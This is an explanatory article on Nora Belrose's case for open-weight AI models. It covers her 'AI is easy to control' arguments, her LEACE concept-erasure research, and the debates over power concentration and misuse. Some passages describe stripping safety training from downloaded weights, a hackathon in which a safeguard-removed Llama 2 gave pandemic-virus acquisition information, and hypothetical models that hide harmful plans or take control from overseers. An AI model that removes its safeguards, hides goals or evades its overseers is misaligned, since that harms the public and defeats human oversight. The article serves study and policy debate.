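# Nora Belrose's case for open-weight AI models and against restrictive AI regulation

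## Nora Belrose, open weights and her public record

Nora Belrose is a machine-learning researcher who heads interpretability research at EleutherAI, a non-profit organisation that builds AI models and publishes them in full. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network and why it produces its outputs. Since 2023 Belrose has also argued publicly about how dangerous advanced AI is and what governments should do about it. She thinks people can control AI systems more easily than many safety researchers believe. She opposes a government-imposed halt to AI development and favours, with reservations, letting developers publish the files that make their models work. AI companies, researchers and legislators disagree about whether anyone should be able to download the most capable models or whether those models should stay on their developers' servers.

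EleutherAI began as a group of programmers on the chat platform Discord. The group wrote 28 papers and trained dozens of models within eighteen months, according to The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization*. Its releases included the language model GPT-NeoX-20B and the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of training text. It has continued this work, announcing another training dataset, the Common Pile, in June 2025 and publishing a retrospective on its summer programme of open AI research in May 2026.

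Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with a programme on the potential risks of advanced AI, has funded Belrose's work there. It recommended $2,642,273 over four years so that she could study interpretability and hire others to help. On her profile at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, Belrose says she is interested in building tools to "read & control the minds of AI systems", and in 2025 she was publishing such tools on the site for anyone to download. In early December 2026, EleutherAI's *Staff* page still listed her as Head of Interpretability, with a team whose subjects include the safety of open-weight models.

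Belrose's employer, EleutherAI, has its own head of policy, Aviya Skowron. Mozilla (2024) published the comments that it, EleutherAI and Hugging Face jointly submitted on California's AI bill SB 1047. Those comments give the three organisations' views and are not evidence of Belrose's own. Her best-known partner in the public debate is Quintin Pope, who is outside EleutherAI. Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* profiled him as a doctoral student in computer science. He and Belrose launched a website called AI Optimism in late 2023.

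### What it means to release weights

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the model at first produces gibberish. Training changes them in small steps until the model predicts text well, and further rounds teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. What the model has learned is stored in the weights, which are saved as a file. Anyone who has that file, the software to run it and enough hardware can use the model.

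Developers of closed models, such as Claude and GPT, keep the weights private. Customers send text to the developer's servers and get text back. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Nathan Lambert (2026), a researcher who builds open models himself, distinguishes open-weight models from fully open ones. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, such as Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi or the DeepSeek models. Fully open models also come with their training data and code, as did Pythia, a family of models in many sizes that EleutherAI released in April 2023. Some releases fall in between. Nvidia, for example, publishes much, but not all, of the data behind its Nemotron models.

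| | Closed model | Open-weight model | Fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run it on one's own hardware, unseen by the developer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Read the weights and the activity inside the network | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tune it (train it further) for any purpose | Only as far as the developer's service allows | Yes | Yes |
| Inspect the training data and repeat the training | No | No | Yes, with enough computing power |
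| Developer can withdraw or change it for every user | Yes | No | No |

People use "open source" for both kinds of release, which blurs these differences. Amjad Masad, chief executive of the software company Replit, objected to that usage in a post that Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in his newsletter *AI #48* in January 2024. Masad compared releasing weights without data to releasing Linux only as a finished program, with no source code. Users could run it, but they could not reproduce it, contribute improvements or easily check it for hidden backdoors. Belrose writes "open source" when asked about weights, so her use of the term does not show whether she also wants the data published.

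The rows on oversight and fine-tuning matter most for policy. A company that runs a closed model can log what customers ask, filter requests and answers, and suspend accounts. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this when someone else runs a downloaded copy. The copy is still trained to refuse harmful requests, but that behavior is stored in the weights, and a downloader can train it away at a small fraction of the original training cost. The same freedom to run and modify the model lets a hospital use it without sending patient records to an outside company, and lets a university researcher examine its internals and experiment on them.

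In principle, licences restrict some of this. Lambert describes permissive licences, such as those on DeepSeek's models, which allow almost any use, and custom licences with conditions. For example, Moonshot requires a separate agreement from large companies that sell access to its Kimi K3 model, and several developers forbid certain uses. He notes that much of this has yet to come before a court. A licence also restrains only people whom the developer can find and who have something to lose.

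A developer cannot take back model weights once it has released them. Each download is a complete copy that works without further contact with the developer. If the developer discovers a dangerous ability a month later, it can delete the file from its site and publish a safer version, but the old copies will still work, and their owners can share them. The developer of a closed model can correct a mistake for all users at once. Anyone deciding whether to publish weights therefore has to predict what people will do with the model for years afterwards, including with fine-tuning methods that do not yet exist.

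### Her statements on open weights, 2023 to 2026

The record begins with Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (September 2023), an essay for a week of debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site whose users take a strong interest in catastrophic risks. She argues that a pause would weaken safety research, make a sudden jump in AI capabilities more likely and push development into laxer countries. She does not discuss releasing weights, though two of her points also appear in arguments for open models. The first is that researchers can read and change everything inside a neural network, and the second is that a sudden jump would put immense power in the hands of one or a few AIs. The first point would not justify releasing weights on its own, because a company that keeps its weights secret can read and change them as freely as someone who downloads open weights.

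Her argument for release comes in the comments under the essay. One reader found the piece one-sided and asked whether Belrose was sympathetic to other ways of slowing AI down, such as labs not publishing model weights. Belrose agreed with regulation that depends on tests for dangerous capabilities, and with the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to make developers liable for harm from runaway AI. She was not opposed to the United States trying to slow other countries, depending on the details. She partly disagreed with the idea that labs should not publish weights.

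Belrose wrote five sentences about open weights. She saw "a plausible case" that publishing weights spreads capabilities more widely and so lowers the risk of "foom", forum slang for an AI rapidly becoming vastly more capable. She added that it improves security through transparency. She thought the worry about misuse was real but "generally exaggerated". She also favoured open source "relatively strongly" as a matter of principle, apart from its effects. She was therefore inclined to support publishing weights "but with reservations", and she took the same view of laboratories publishing their capabilities research.

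This position is more guarded and less political than the label "open-source advocate" would suggest. Her first reason is safety. In the essay above the thread, she had written that almost all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI with aims its makers did not intend, comes from sudden jumps in capability. If wide distribution makes such jumps less likely, it reduces the danger that worries opponents of release. She holds her normative reason most firmly but explains it least, and she does not name the principle behind it. She also does not explain her reservations, or say how capable a model would have to be before they outweighed her reasons for release.

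Belrose called fears of misuse exaggerated when the freely available models were far weaker than today's, so applying her remark to current models requires a new argument. On Lambert's timeline, the main open-weight releases up to that month were Meta's LLaMA and Llama 2 and the small Mistral 7B. DeepSeek R1 followed in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026.

Belrose and Pope published "AI is easy to control" on the AI Optimism site late in 2023. Steven Byrnes (2023), a safety researcher who is much more pessimistic than they are, replied soon afterwards, on 1 December, in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*. He describes most of the essay as addressing one narrow question, whether the problem of controlling AI has an easy technical solution. The answer has consequences for open weights but does not settle who should hold them. Because Belrose and Pope wrote the essay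 together, readers cannot attribute every sentence to Belrose.

On 16 January 2024 the journalist Robert Wright recorded a conversation with Belrose for his podcast. The contents list in *Inside the Mind of AI* (Wright, 2024) shows that the subscribers' portion includes a segment of a little over four minutes called "Why Nora supports open-source AI". The title confirms her support in early 2024 but doesn't give her reasons, which may differ from those of other supporters of open models.

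Her posts on X from the same weeks are easier to read because *AI #48* reproduces a long exchange between her, the researcher Jessica Taylor and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most prominent people warning of extinction from AI. Mowshowitz disagreed with nearly all of what she wrote but called her and Pope "the closest thing we have to Worthy Opponents". The exchange is about whether language models will develop goals of their own, and open weights do not come up. The same issue has a section on the dangers of open weights, but there he quotes Masad and others, not Belrose.

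The date of a second conversation with Wright is uncertain. Wright (2024), in *Interpreting AI's Acceleration*, dates the recording to 18 February 2024, but the segment titles refer to "reasoning" as the force behind AI's latest acceleration and to "chain-of-thought", the step-by-step working that became a selling point of new models in late 2024. The year may be a mistake for 2025. If so, this is the most recent discussion of open-source AI in the record. The subscribers' portion opens with a segment of almost thirteen minutes titled "To open source or not to open source AI?", three times as long as the segment in the first conversation. The public notes again give only titles, and this one is a question, so it doesn't show which side she took.

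Machine Learning Street Talk's *Nora Belrose* (2024) is a two-and-a-half-hour podcast interview released in November. It covers Belrose's methods for removing a concept from a neural network, her objections to common arguments for AI catastrophe, and her interest in Buddhism as a guide to life once machines do most of the work. The published description does not mention open weights.

The evidence of her views from 2025 and 2026 consists of her job title, her team's research on open-weight safety and her own uploads to Hugging Face. She still works in the open, and nothing in this evidence suggests that she has changed her mind. But it is weak evidence that her view has stayed the same, since a researcher can keep releasing small research models while coming to doubt that companies should release their largest ones. Her September 2023 comment remains the source to rely on for her reasons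 in her own words.

### The one per cent estimate

These remarks rest on a judgement that AI is unlikely to destroy humanity. Byrnes reports that in "AI is easy to control", Belrose and Pope put the risk of human extinction from future AI at about 1 per cent and called it "a tail risk worth considering, but not the dominant source of risk".

Two other estimates are easy to confuse with that one. In the debate on pausing AI, Belrose, writing for herself, put the existential risk from technical failures of alignment at 1 to 2 per cent. She counts permanent tyranny as an existential risk, so the term covers more than extinction. But her estimate covers only cases where developers fail to make an AI do what they intend, not cases where people do harm with an AI that obeys them. Pope told Oregon State University that he put the probability of "pure AI doom" below 1 per cent. All three numbers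 are personal judgements about an event without precedent, so the difference between 1 and 2 per cent means little. The gap between these estimates and the views of people such as Byrnes, who thinks a catastrophic takeover is the likely outcome, matters more.

Because Belrose thinks AI is so unlikely to escape human control, she gives more weight to other dangers. She fears the government needed to enforce a worldwide pause more than she values any protection the pause would give against misaligned AI. The same reasoning applies to open weights. Someone who expects AI to break free will want as few people as possible to be able to build on the most capable systems, while someone who expects it to obey will ask whose orders it follows and whether only a handful of companies and governments should be able to give them.

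Someone could accept the low estimate of 1 per cent and still oppose releasing the weights, because an obedient model will also obey a criminal. Her case for release therefore depends heavily on her judgement that people exaggerate misuse, and she offered no evidence for that judgement in the comment where she made it.

Byrnes objects to the estimate for a different reason. He argues that even if an easy method of control exists, people may not use it. Some will build an AI that single-mindedly pursues a goal they badly want, such as winning a war or making money. Others will think it unethical to create minds that only serve, and a few will simply want to see what happens. He expects well-supervised and uncontrolled AIs to exist side by side and is unsure which would prevail, though he leans towards pessimism. He argues that this uncertainty alone should prevent anyone who thinks the matter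 through from arriving at a figure as low as 1 per cent.

That argument bears directly on open weights, though Byrnes does not mention them in it. While a model stays closed, its developer decides whether to apply the control methods that Belrose considers so effective. After a release, everyone who downloads the model makes that decision separately, so an estimate based on how easily AI can be controlled must also account for how many downloaders will apply those methods.

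## Open weights and safety research

The control methods behind Belrose's optimism all require access to a model's weights. Many supporters of open models add that outsiders should have this access too, because safety research needs it. Their argument runs as follows:

1. People who can read and change a network's weights and internal activity can study and correct it far more easily than anyone can study or correct a brain.
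2. Much useful safety research needs that access.
3. Outsiders do research that developers would not do, or would not publish.
4. Releasing weights therefore improves safety.

Belrose argued for the first premise at length in 2023. She came closest to making the whole argument when she remarked that publishing weights improves security through transparency. EleutherAI and other supporters have stated the other premises most fully.

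### Reading and changing a neural network

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose compares training an AI with raising a child. Brain scans show neural activity only coarsely, and electrodes reach a tiny fraction of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Parents therefore have to influence children from the outside, through examples, rewards and punishments, and children sometimes do the opposite of what they are told. Belrose calls the brain a black box but a neural network a white box, because researchers can read every number in the network and change any of them with almost no effort.

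Training relies on this access. Developers choose a measure of error, called the loss, such as how badly the model predicts the next word. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates, for every weight at once, how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. These rates make up the gradient, ∇L. Gradient descent moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

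w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here w is the list of weights and η sets the step size. If raising one weight would increase the loss at a rate of 2, and η is 0.01, the step lowers that weight by 0.02. Training repeats this step until the loss stops falling.

Belrose concludes from this that if a model gave helpful answers while secretly planning to kill its users, training would work against the plan. The plan would have to run on the same weights as everything else, so gradient descent would act on it too. Gradient descent also tends to find the simplest solution that performs well, and the plan would not improve the model's ratings. In a passage that Byrnes quotes from Belrose and Pope's joint essay, they add that training can dismantle the circuitry behind the plan and reuse it for something that improves performance.

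The formula also shows where this could fail. A weight's gradient is zero if changing the weight would not alter the loss. A plan that lies dormant throughout training and never affects an answer adds nothing to the loss, so gradient descent does not change the weights to remove it. Belrose then has to rely on the tendency toward simple solutions, which is not guaranteed to hold. One reader of her essay suggested that training that rewards long-term planning might produce a system that sees killing people as a route to power. The reader doubted that current interpretability tools could distinguish a model that behaves well everywhere from one that does so only in training. Belrose agreed elsewhere in the thread that the question is whether good behaviour carries over from training to new situations, and she thought the evidence from language models strongly suggested that it does.

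Other critics say that access to the weights is less useful than it seems. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group long pessimistic about controlling advanced AI, sees a "huge gap" between having the weights and understanding what happens inside. In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, he counts having the weights as a reason for hope, but one that slow progress in interpretability research undermines. Byrnes says it might take him decades to explain satisfactorily why a language model reliably answers "apple" to some prompt and not "banana", whereas aircraft designers could probably explain an odd tilt in their plane quite quickly. Developers have always had complete access to their own models, yet MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* argues that they control them poorly, because automated processes "grow" modern AIs and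 no human designs them.

Belrose's comparison with brains still holds despite these objections, because even someone who barely understands a network can retrain it in ways that nobody can retrain a brain. But the objections do count against concluding that networks are easy to control just because they are easier to control than brains.

Byrnes's main complaint is that the argument fits only systems trained like today's language models. He expects the most powerful future AI to be more like a brain, learning from rewards and changing its own weights as it works. People can keep a desire secret for years without their brains overwriting it, so at least one kind of learning system does not remove hidden aims. Belrose and Pope also see an advantage in being able to reset an AI and repeat an experiment exactly. Byrnes replies that if a system learns in use, even reading the morning newspaper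 changes its weights from the ones researchers tested.

Belrose answered in the comments, speaking for herself and not for Pope. She said the argument requires only that people adjust a system's internals directly, with something like gradient descent, instead of influencing it from outside, so it doesn't depend on future AI resembling a language model. Researchers could let a system keep learning in various test environments and watch what happened. She conceded that such learning is less stable, but said the instability would damage the system's abilities as well as its alignment. A critic would have to show that alignment suffers much more, and in ways that testing would miss. Her answer is most convincing when the test resembles the eventual use. A few weeks of testing reveal less about a system that will keep learning for years, and if its developer releases the weights, every downloaded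 copy will learn different things.

Sam Marks, another researcher, commented on Byrnes's post that he was optimistic about systems not much smarter than the smartest people, but worried most about far smarter ones. Belrose and Pope's essay holds that each generation of controllable AIs can help control the next, indefinitely. Ryan Greenblatt objected that this works only if "controllable" means that the AI shares its overseers' aims, because people who have merely stopped one generation from causing a catastrophe cannot count on its honest help with the next. Marks guessed that this was his biggest disagreement with the pair.

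Developers have access to a model's internals whether or not they release the weights. The case for release therefore depends on whether safety research needs that access, and on whether outsiders would use it for work that developers neglect or don't publish.

### LEACE

Belrose's own research includes work that nobody could do through a chat window. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) removes a concept such as gender or part of speech from a model's internal activity so that researchers can see how the model behaves without it.

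As a model processes text, each layer represents each word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, a vector. The simplest tool for detecting a concept in that vector is a linear classifier, which multiplies each number by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved exactly when all such classifiers fail. No linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if, and only if, every class has the same average vector:

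E[X | Z = i] = E[X] for every class i

X is the activity and Z is the class, such as noun or verb. A classifier's average score for a class equals its score for the class's average vector, so if the averages coincide, every class gets the same score on average. Under the convex loss functions that the proof covers, which include the usual ones, variation around that average never reduces the loss.

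Many edits would make the averages equal. LEACE is the one that changes the vectors least, measured by mean squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average vector over all classes. W "whitens" the activity, rescaling it so that it varies equally in every direction. P keeps only the directions in which the whitened activity is correlated with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. The formula subtracts the result from x.

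Take activity with just two coordinates, already whitened and centred on zero, and two equally common classes with averages at (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0). W then changes nothing and μ is (0, 0). The averages differ only in the first coordinate, so P turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁, 0), and

r(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, x₂) − (x₁, 0) = (0, x₂)

A point at (0.9, −1.2) moves to (0, −1.2). Both classes now average (0, 0), and no linear classifier can beat a constant guess.

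A nonlinear classifier might still separate the two classes. For example, the second coordinate might always be near zero for one class and large, positive or negative, for the other. Both classes would still average zero, but squaring the coordinate would separate them. Belrose and her co-authors conjecture that nobody can block every nonlinear method without damaging the activity, unless they know in detail how the data arose.

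In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to the vectors that AI models produce from chest X-rays, to erase whether the patient had a chest tube. The tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. They also proved that when a concept is correlated with the task, erasing it across the whole population must either destroy the linear signal for the task or leave the concept linearly detectable within groups like these.

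Belrose's team erased linearly encoded part-of-speech information at every layer of seven language models and measured how well the models still predicted text, in bits per byte, where lower is better. Meta's LLaMA 7B went from 0.69 to 1.73, while erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. EleutherAI's Pythia 12B went from 0.62 to 3.20, worse than the 2.66 achievable from word frequencies alone. The team took this as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on grammar encoded in this way.

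LEACE worked less well as a remedy for bias. The team erased gender from the vectors that BERT, an older model, produced from short biographies. The gap in how reliably a classifier recognised men's and women's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while its accuracy fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. But when the team retrained the classifier on the erased vectors, the gap rose to 0.158.

Both steps need white-box access. To calculate μ, W and P, the team had to record the models' internal vectors, using about four million tokens (words or word fragments) of text for each family of language models. To apply the formula, it had to alter the vectors between layers and let the computation continue. Outsiders can't do either through a service that only takes in and returns text. They can still test such a service for dangerous answers or ways around its safeguards, so much safety research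 needs white-box access, but not all of it.

### What open models have made possible

EleutherAI built the Pythia models for this kind of work. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2023) describes 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights. EleutherAI trained one set on the Pile and another on a copy with near-duplicates removed, using the same text in the same order for every model within a set. It saved each model at 154 points in training, called checkpoints, and published all of them along with the data. Researchers can therefore find out when a model acquired a behaviour and what text it had just been trained on.

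In the first studies this made possible, Biderman and colleagues retrained models with most masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones in the last 7 or 21 per cent of training, which reduced gender bias on a targeted test. They also found that a passage's position in the training data did not affect whether a model memorised it. They wrote that earlier research of this kind had overwhelmingly used models or checkpoints that were not public.

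Researchers still use the Pythia suite. *Learning to Read Out* (October 2026), a study of how a model's output layer develops, used it instead of newer suites because its checkpoints cover early training closely. Olmo 3, for example, has none between steps 0 and 1,000. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) compared pairs of Pythia models that differ only in their random starting point, to see how similarly they organise their internal activity. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) followed the 1.4-billion-weight model through 19 checkpoints.

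Other organisations have since released similar material. Willison (2025), in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, reports that the non-profit institute Ai2 published the model's training data, process and checkpoints. Ai2 says this lets people trace the model's reasoning back to the data and training decisions behind it. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used checkpoints from Pythia, Olmo 3 and Olmo 3's predecessor.

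This is good evidence that outsiders do valuable research when they have the materials. But most of these studies are basic science about how models learn, and turning them into a method for making a dangerous system safe would take more work. They also depend on checkpoints and often on training data, but a company that publishes only its finished weights provides neither. Pythia's largest model is also tiny by current standards. The research supports fully open releases of modest models much better than releasing the weights of the most capable ones.

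Some supporters argue more broadly that open releases help alignment. *Open source AI has been vital for alignment* (2023) predicts that the solution to alignment will come from practical tinkering, which requires weights that people are free to alter, and judges that almost every open release up to then had been good for humanity. In *Why release a large language model*, EleutherAI argued that releasing a model resembling GPT-3 would enable more safety research, though it acknowledged a trade-off between risks and benefits. EleutherAI has also pointed out that its models were far behind the frontier and so did little to advance dangerous capabilities, an argument that a company releasing a model near the frontier cannot make.

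### Access without release

Developers' own interpretability teams can study the strongest models, with every checkpoint and all the training data, and some publish their work. The LEACE paper cites a 2021 framework by Anthropic researchers for the idea that networks encode features in linear subspaces, so Belrose's work builds partly on research from a company that keeps its weights private. But an employer still decides which questions its staff pursue and which embarrassing results they can publish, and outsiders cannot repeat an experiment on a model whose weights they cannot access.

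Vetted access would let approved outsiders examine a closed model under agreed conditions. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a related approach, with tiers of release between fully open and fully closed. Researchers could use a method like LEACE without holding the weights. They need only averages and correlations of the model's internal activity, and a way to insert one formula at each layer. A developer could provide both through a secure service while keeping the weights on its own servers. This would give researchers the white-box access they need without an irreversible release.

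The drawback is that someone has to choose the researchers. A developer may turn away its critics or withdraw access after an unwelcome finding, and a student with an odd idea may never apply. An independent body could choose more fairly, but it would still give access to far fewer people than a public download would. Giving approved researchers copies of the weights also risks a leak. In February 2023, Meta offered the first LLaMA models only to researchers who applied, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online.

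Giving vetted researchers access to closed models weakens the case for releasing the most capable models more than the case for releasing small ones. Thousands of people can experiment freely on models like Pythia at little risk, and a smaller group can check the most important results on closed systems. This arrangement works only if developers grant deep access. Where they don't, outsiders can examine only open-weight models this closely.

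### Whether findings carry over

Results from open models may not hold for stronger closed ones. One reason for concern comes from Pythia, where Biderman and colleagues found that after about 45 per cent of training, the models with at least 2.8 billion weights began to do better on tasks whose key terms appeared often in their training data. The smaller models largely lacked this pattern, so a researcher who studied only those would have missed it.

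Results can also differ between model families. *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (2026) measured how strongly concepts affect a model's behaviour. With three of its methods for selecting concepts, the effect was stronger at the end of training than at the start in three Pythia models and OLMo, but weaker in EuroBERT-210M, a different type of model.

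The LEACE theorem assumes nothing about a network's size or design, so the formula would remove linear information from the strongest closed model as surely as from Pythia, at least on the data used to fit it. The effect on the model's behavior would still have to be measured, because it can differ greatly even between models of almost the same size. Erasing part-of-speech information raised the error to 1.73 in LLaMA 7B and 3.57 in Pythia 6.9B.

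The most capable open-weight models are much closer to the closed frontier than Pythia is. Scott Alexander estimated in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026) that the gap was about six months and had been for several years. Findings from these models should therefore apply better to closed frontier models, though a new ability could still appear within those six months. Being closer to the frontier also makes open-weight models more useful to people who want to do harm, so the releases most valuable for safety research are also the hardest to justify on safety grounds.

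## Concentrated power and misuse of open models

Belrose expects future AIs to be much better aligned than people are because, as she said in a forum discussion, "we will have dramatically more control over them than over humans". If she is right, the main danger lies in who holds an advanced AI. That is a reason not to let a few companies or governments be the only holders, but if anyone can download the weights, some of the holders will be criminals.

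### Why easy control could favour central power

Belrose largely left the first consequence to Pope. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, she warns that enforcing a global pause would risk tyranny and refers readers to an essay Pope wrote for the same week of debate.

Pope argues that societies today depend on two limits that AI would remove: nobody can control large numbers of people very precisely, and rich and poor actors draw on roughly the same human intelligence. Developers choose everything an AI sees and learns from, can reset it after each experiment, and don't have to respect any legal rights on its part. Methods for controlling AIs should therefore improve much faster than methods for controlling people. AIs also become more capable with more computing power and data, which favours whoever has the most money. Pope cites OpenAI's change from a non-profit to a "capped profit" company,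 which let it raise the investment it needed. He expects governments, companies and wealthy people to end up buying "extremely loyal intelligence" directly.

His starkest example is a government that has AI systems read all its citizens' messages and decide whom to imprison. In 2023 he thought GPT-4 was probably good enough for this, and that the main obstacle was building the apparatus to collect the messages. He thinks societies probably don't recover from centralisation beyond a certain level.

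One commenter rejected the starting point, arguing that whatever makes an AI easy for people to control also makes it easy for a capable AI to control itself, and so to take control from its overseers. On this view, the AI is a more immediate worry than its owner. Pope agreed that AIs will be better at controlling themselves and other AIs, but he saw this as another force for centralisation. He thought a model would want to escape only if its training data gave it that inclination.

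Pope writes that a pause that bound all the leading labs equally would probably reduce the centralisation of power, because others could catch up. He most fears rules that fix for years who may use the best AI. Running a model costs far less than training it, so a skill that one AI has learned can spread cheaply, and such rules would stop it from spreading. This comes close to an argument for open weights, but he does not list releasing them among his policies. A cheap closed service would also meet his aim as long as its owner let everyone use it.

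In her own comment, Belrose makes the narrower claim that publishing weights might make a sudden jump less likely. In her essay, such a jump concentrates power in the AIs themselves, so this is not an argument about companies and governments. She may have made that argument in a six-minute segment titled "Two roads to AI authoritarianism" in her second conversation with Wright.

Other supporters of open models make the argument about concentrated power openly. Jeremy Howard argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that if access is restricted, only groups rich enough to train models, or ruthless enough to steal them, will have the most powerful technology. He thinks such groups could become stronger than any state. Scott Alexander, who is neutral on open weights overall, wrote in Astral Codex Ten that open weights could determine whether people enter the AI age as "free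 yeomen" or "corporate serfs".

### Whether downloads spread power

Someone who can download and adapt a model can't necessarily build the next one. Alexander recalls objecting to OpenAI's original plan to be open because he assumed that anyone with the weights could become their own frontier lab. He now thinks this assumption was wrong, since frontier progress takes enormous computing power that downloaders don't have.

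Running a model takes hardware too. A university with one server and a government with a data centre can have the same weights, but if the government has 10,000 times the hardware, it can get roughly 10,000 times the work out of them. Pope's surveillance state gets its power from running models at this scale. Giving its citizens the same weights would not close the gap, and publishing the weights would give the model to governments that could never have trained it.

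Revenue is also concentrated. Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* cites a Mozilla report in which 79 per cent of developers build with open models, which do about a third of the work but earn 4 per cent of the revenue. Users benefit from the low price, but most of the revenue that could pay for new data centres goes to closed companies. Artzi's *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* accepts that open models may reduce concentration of power but calls money a neglected constraint. Open-source software thrives on labour from volunteers, who cannot supply data centres as they supply code.

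Releasing a model's weights does protect users from its supplier. No company can cut off a downloaded model, raise its price or change its terms. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, warns that an institution controlling access to frontier models can start to see itself as the technology's governor, however good its intentions. Open weights give that institution's customers an alternative. They offer citizens much less protection against a state that has more chips than they do, and none against a model that a state trains in secret and never releases.

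Belrose's claim about sudden jumps has the same limit. If many people hold a model close to the frontier, no single developer starts far ahead. But if the jump comes from AI automating its own research on vast numbers of chips, people with only the weights could not keep up. *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, a 2025 post, reaches the opposite conclusion. It predicts that release will become harmful once models can speed up algorithmic progress by about 1.5 times, which is when her argument would matter most.

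### Misuse and marginal risk

Pope remarks that a model typically behaves according to the last control technique applied to it. He meant this as evidence that models are controllable, but it also explains why open models are easy to misuse. Anyone who downloads an open model can apply the last technique themselves and train the safeguards away.

One reader pointed out the gap in a comment on Belrose's essay. The reader thought an AI "aligned enough not to exterminate us" might come about naturally, but one that bad actors could not misuse seemed nearly impossible. Byrnes was also responding to Belrose when he warned that some people will choose not to use the available controls. The other critics in this section respond to the general case for open weights.

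Much of their disagreement is about marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what existing tools and information already allow:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

The world "without it" still contains search engines, textbooks, closed AI services and every open model people have already downloaded. Belrose did not use the term, but one way to defend her judgement that misuse is "generally exaggerated" is to show that most of the feared harm would happen anyway.

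In *Propaganda or Science*, published in late 2023, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn set out what critics of releasing open models would have to prove. They would have to show that a model provides information people cannot easily find elsewhere, and that lacking this information is a serious obstacle to making a weapon. Building an atomic bomb, for example, is hard mainly because refined uranium is hard to get, so censoring physics textbooks would achieve little.

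The dispute at the time centred on a hackathon that Gopal and colleagues organised. Participants openly posed as attackers and asked two versions of Meta's Llama 2 how to obtain the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. The standard version mostly refused, but a version with its safeguards removed gave some participants nearly all the key information. The organisers concluded that releasing the weights of more advanced models would spread the knowledge needed for biological weapons.

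The experiment had no comparison group using only the internet, so it showed that safeguards could be removed but could not measure marginal risk. Participants also wasted a lot of time on the model's errors. 1a3orn traced the biological citations in a prominent policy paper against releasing highly capable models and found that they rested on this kind of evidence or on statements by AI companies that had not published their data. One of Gopal's co-authors replied that they were concerned about future models, and conceded that their paper had not made this clear enough. 1a3orn was right about the evidence of 2023, but weak evidence of danger from Llama 2 is of little use in judging models released three years later.

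Models had improved by 2025, when Anthropic announced that it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Opus 4 is a closed model, and the announcement did not show that it would provide such help. Still, according to the 2025 post mentioned above, several models had outscored expert virologists on a test of practical virology. Its author thought other companies had, or would soon have, models that could significantly help amateurs.

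The author estimates that releasing the weights of such models would cause about 100,000 more expected deaths a year than if only well-guarded closed models had these abilities. Nearly all of these deaths come from a small chance of catastrophe. COVID-19 killed about 30 million people, and the author thinks open models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would add only 30,000 expected deaths a year, so the 100,000 figure requires an increase nearer 0.3 points or some allowance for worse pandemics. The author calls the estimate very uncertain.

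Even so, the author thinks release at this level probably does more good than harm, because it helps outside safety research and makes the public more aware of AI. This argument doesn't help Belrose, because it depends on the author's estimate that the chance of an AI takeover is roughly 30 per cent. At that level, even a small reduction could save more lives than misuse would take. Belrose puts the risk of alignment failures at 1 to 2 per cent, so safety research has far less risk to reduce. The author also says that the deaths from misuse would probably not be worth accepting if society seemed likely to handle future risks reasonably. Someone as optimistic as Belrose therefore needs either a much lower estimate of misuse or a much stronger argument about concentrated power.

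Alexander is less worried about biology, noting that the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism incidents is zero. He expects AI to make small attacks somewhat worse before it makes enormous ones possible, and he expects governments to ban open weights after the first of these small attacks. He admits that AI may improve too fast for a small attack to come first. A ban also wouldn't disable the copies people had already downloaded.

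Hacking is the more immediate danger. Alexander writes that AIs can already hack effectively and that the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. He predicts billions of dollars in damage but not the collapse of the internet, because he expects governments to act long before that.

That forecast supports Belrose only against the most extreme fears of misuse. Billions of dollars in damage would still count as added risk, except for damage from attacks that criminals could have carried out anyway with closed services or older models.

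### Delaying release and filtering training data

Several proposals fall between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Sam Marks, who commented on Belrose and Pope's essay, suggested one in *Thoughts on open source AI*. It borrows from cryptography, where researchers who find a flaw tell the affected parties first and publish the details later. Google gave people 90 days to stop using the SHA-1 algorithm before it released its attack. Under Marks's plan, evaluators would look for new harms using everything downloaders would have, including fine-tuning and the best closed models. They would disclose their findings, and the developer could publish the weights once society had prepared, for example by giving everyone a tool that detects the model's phishing emails.

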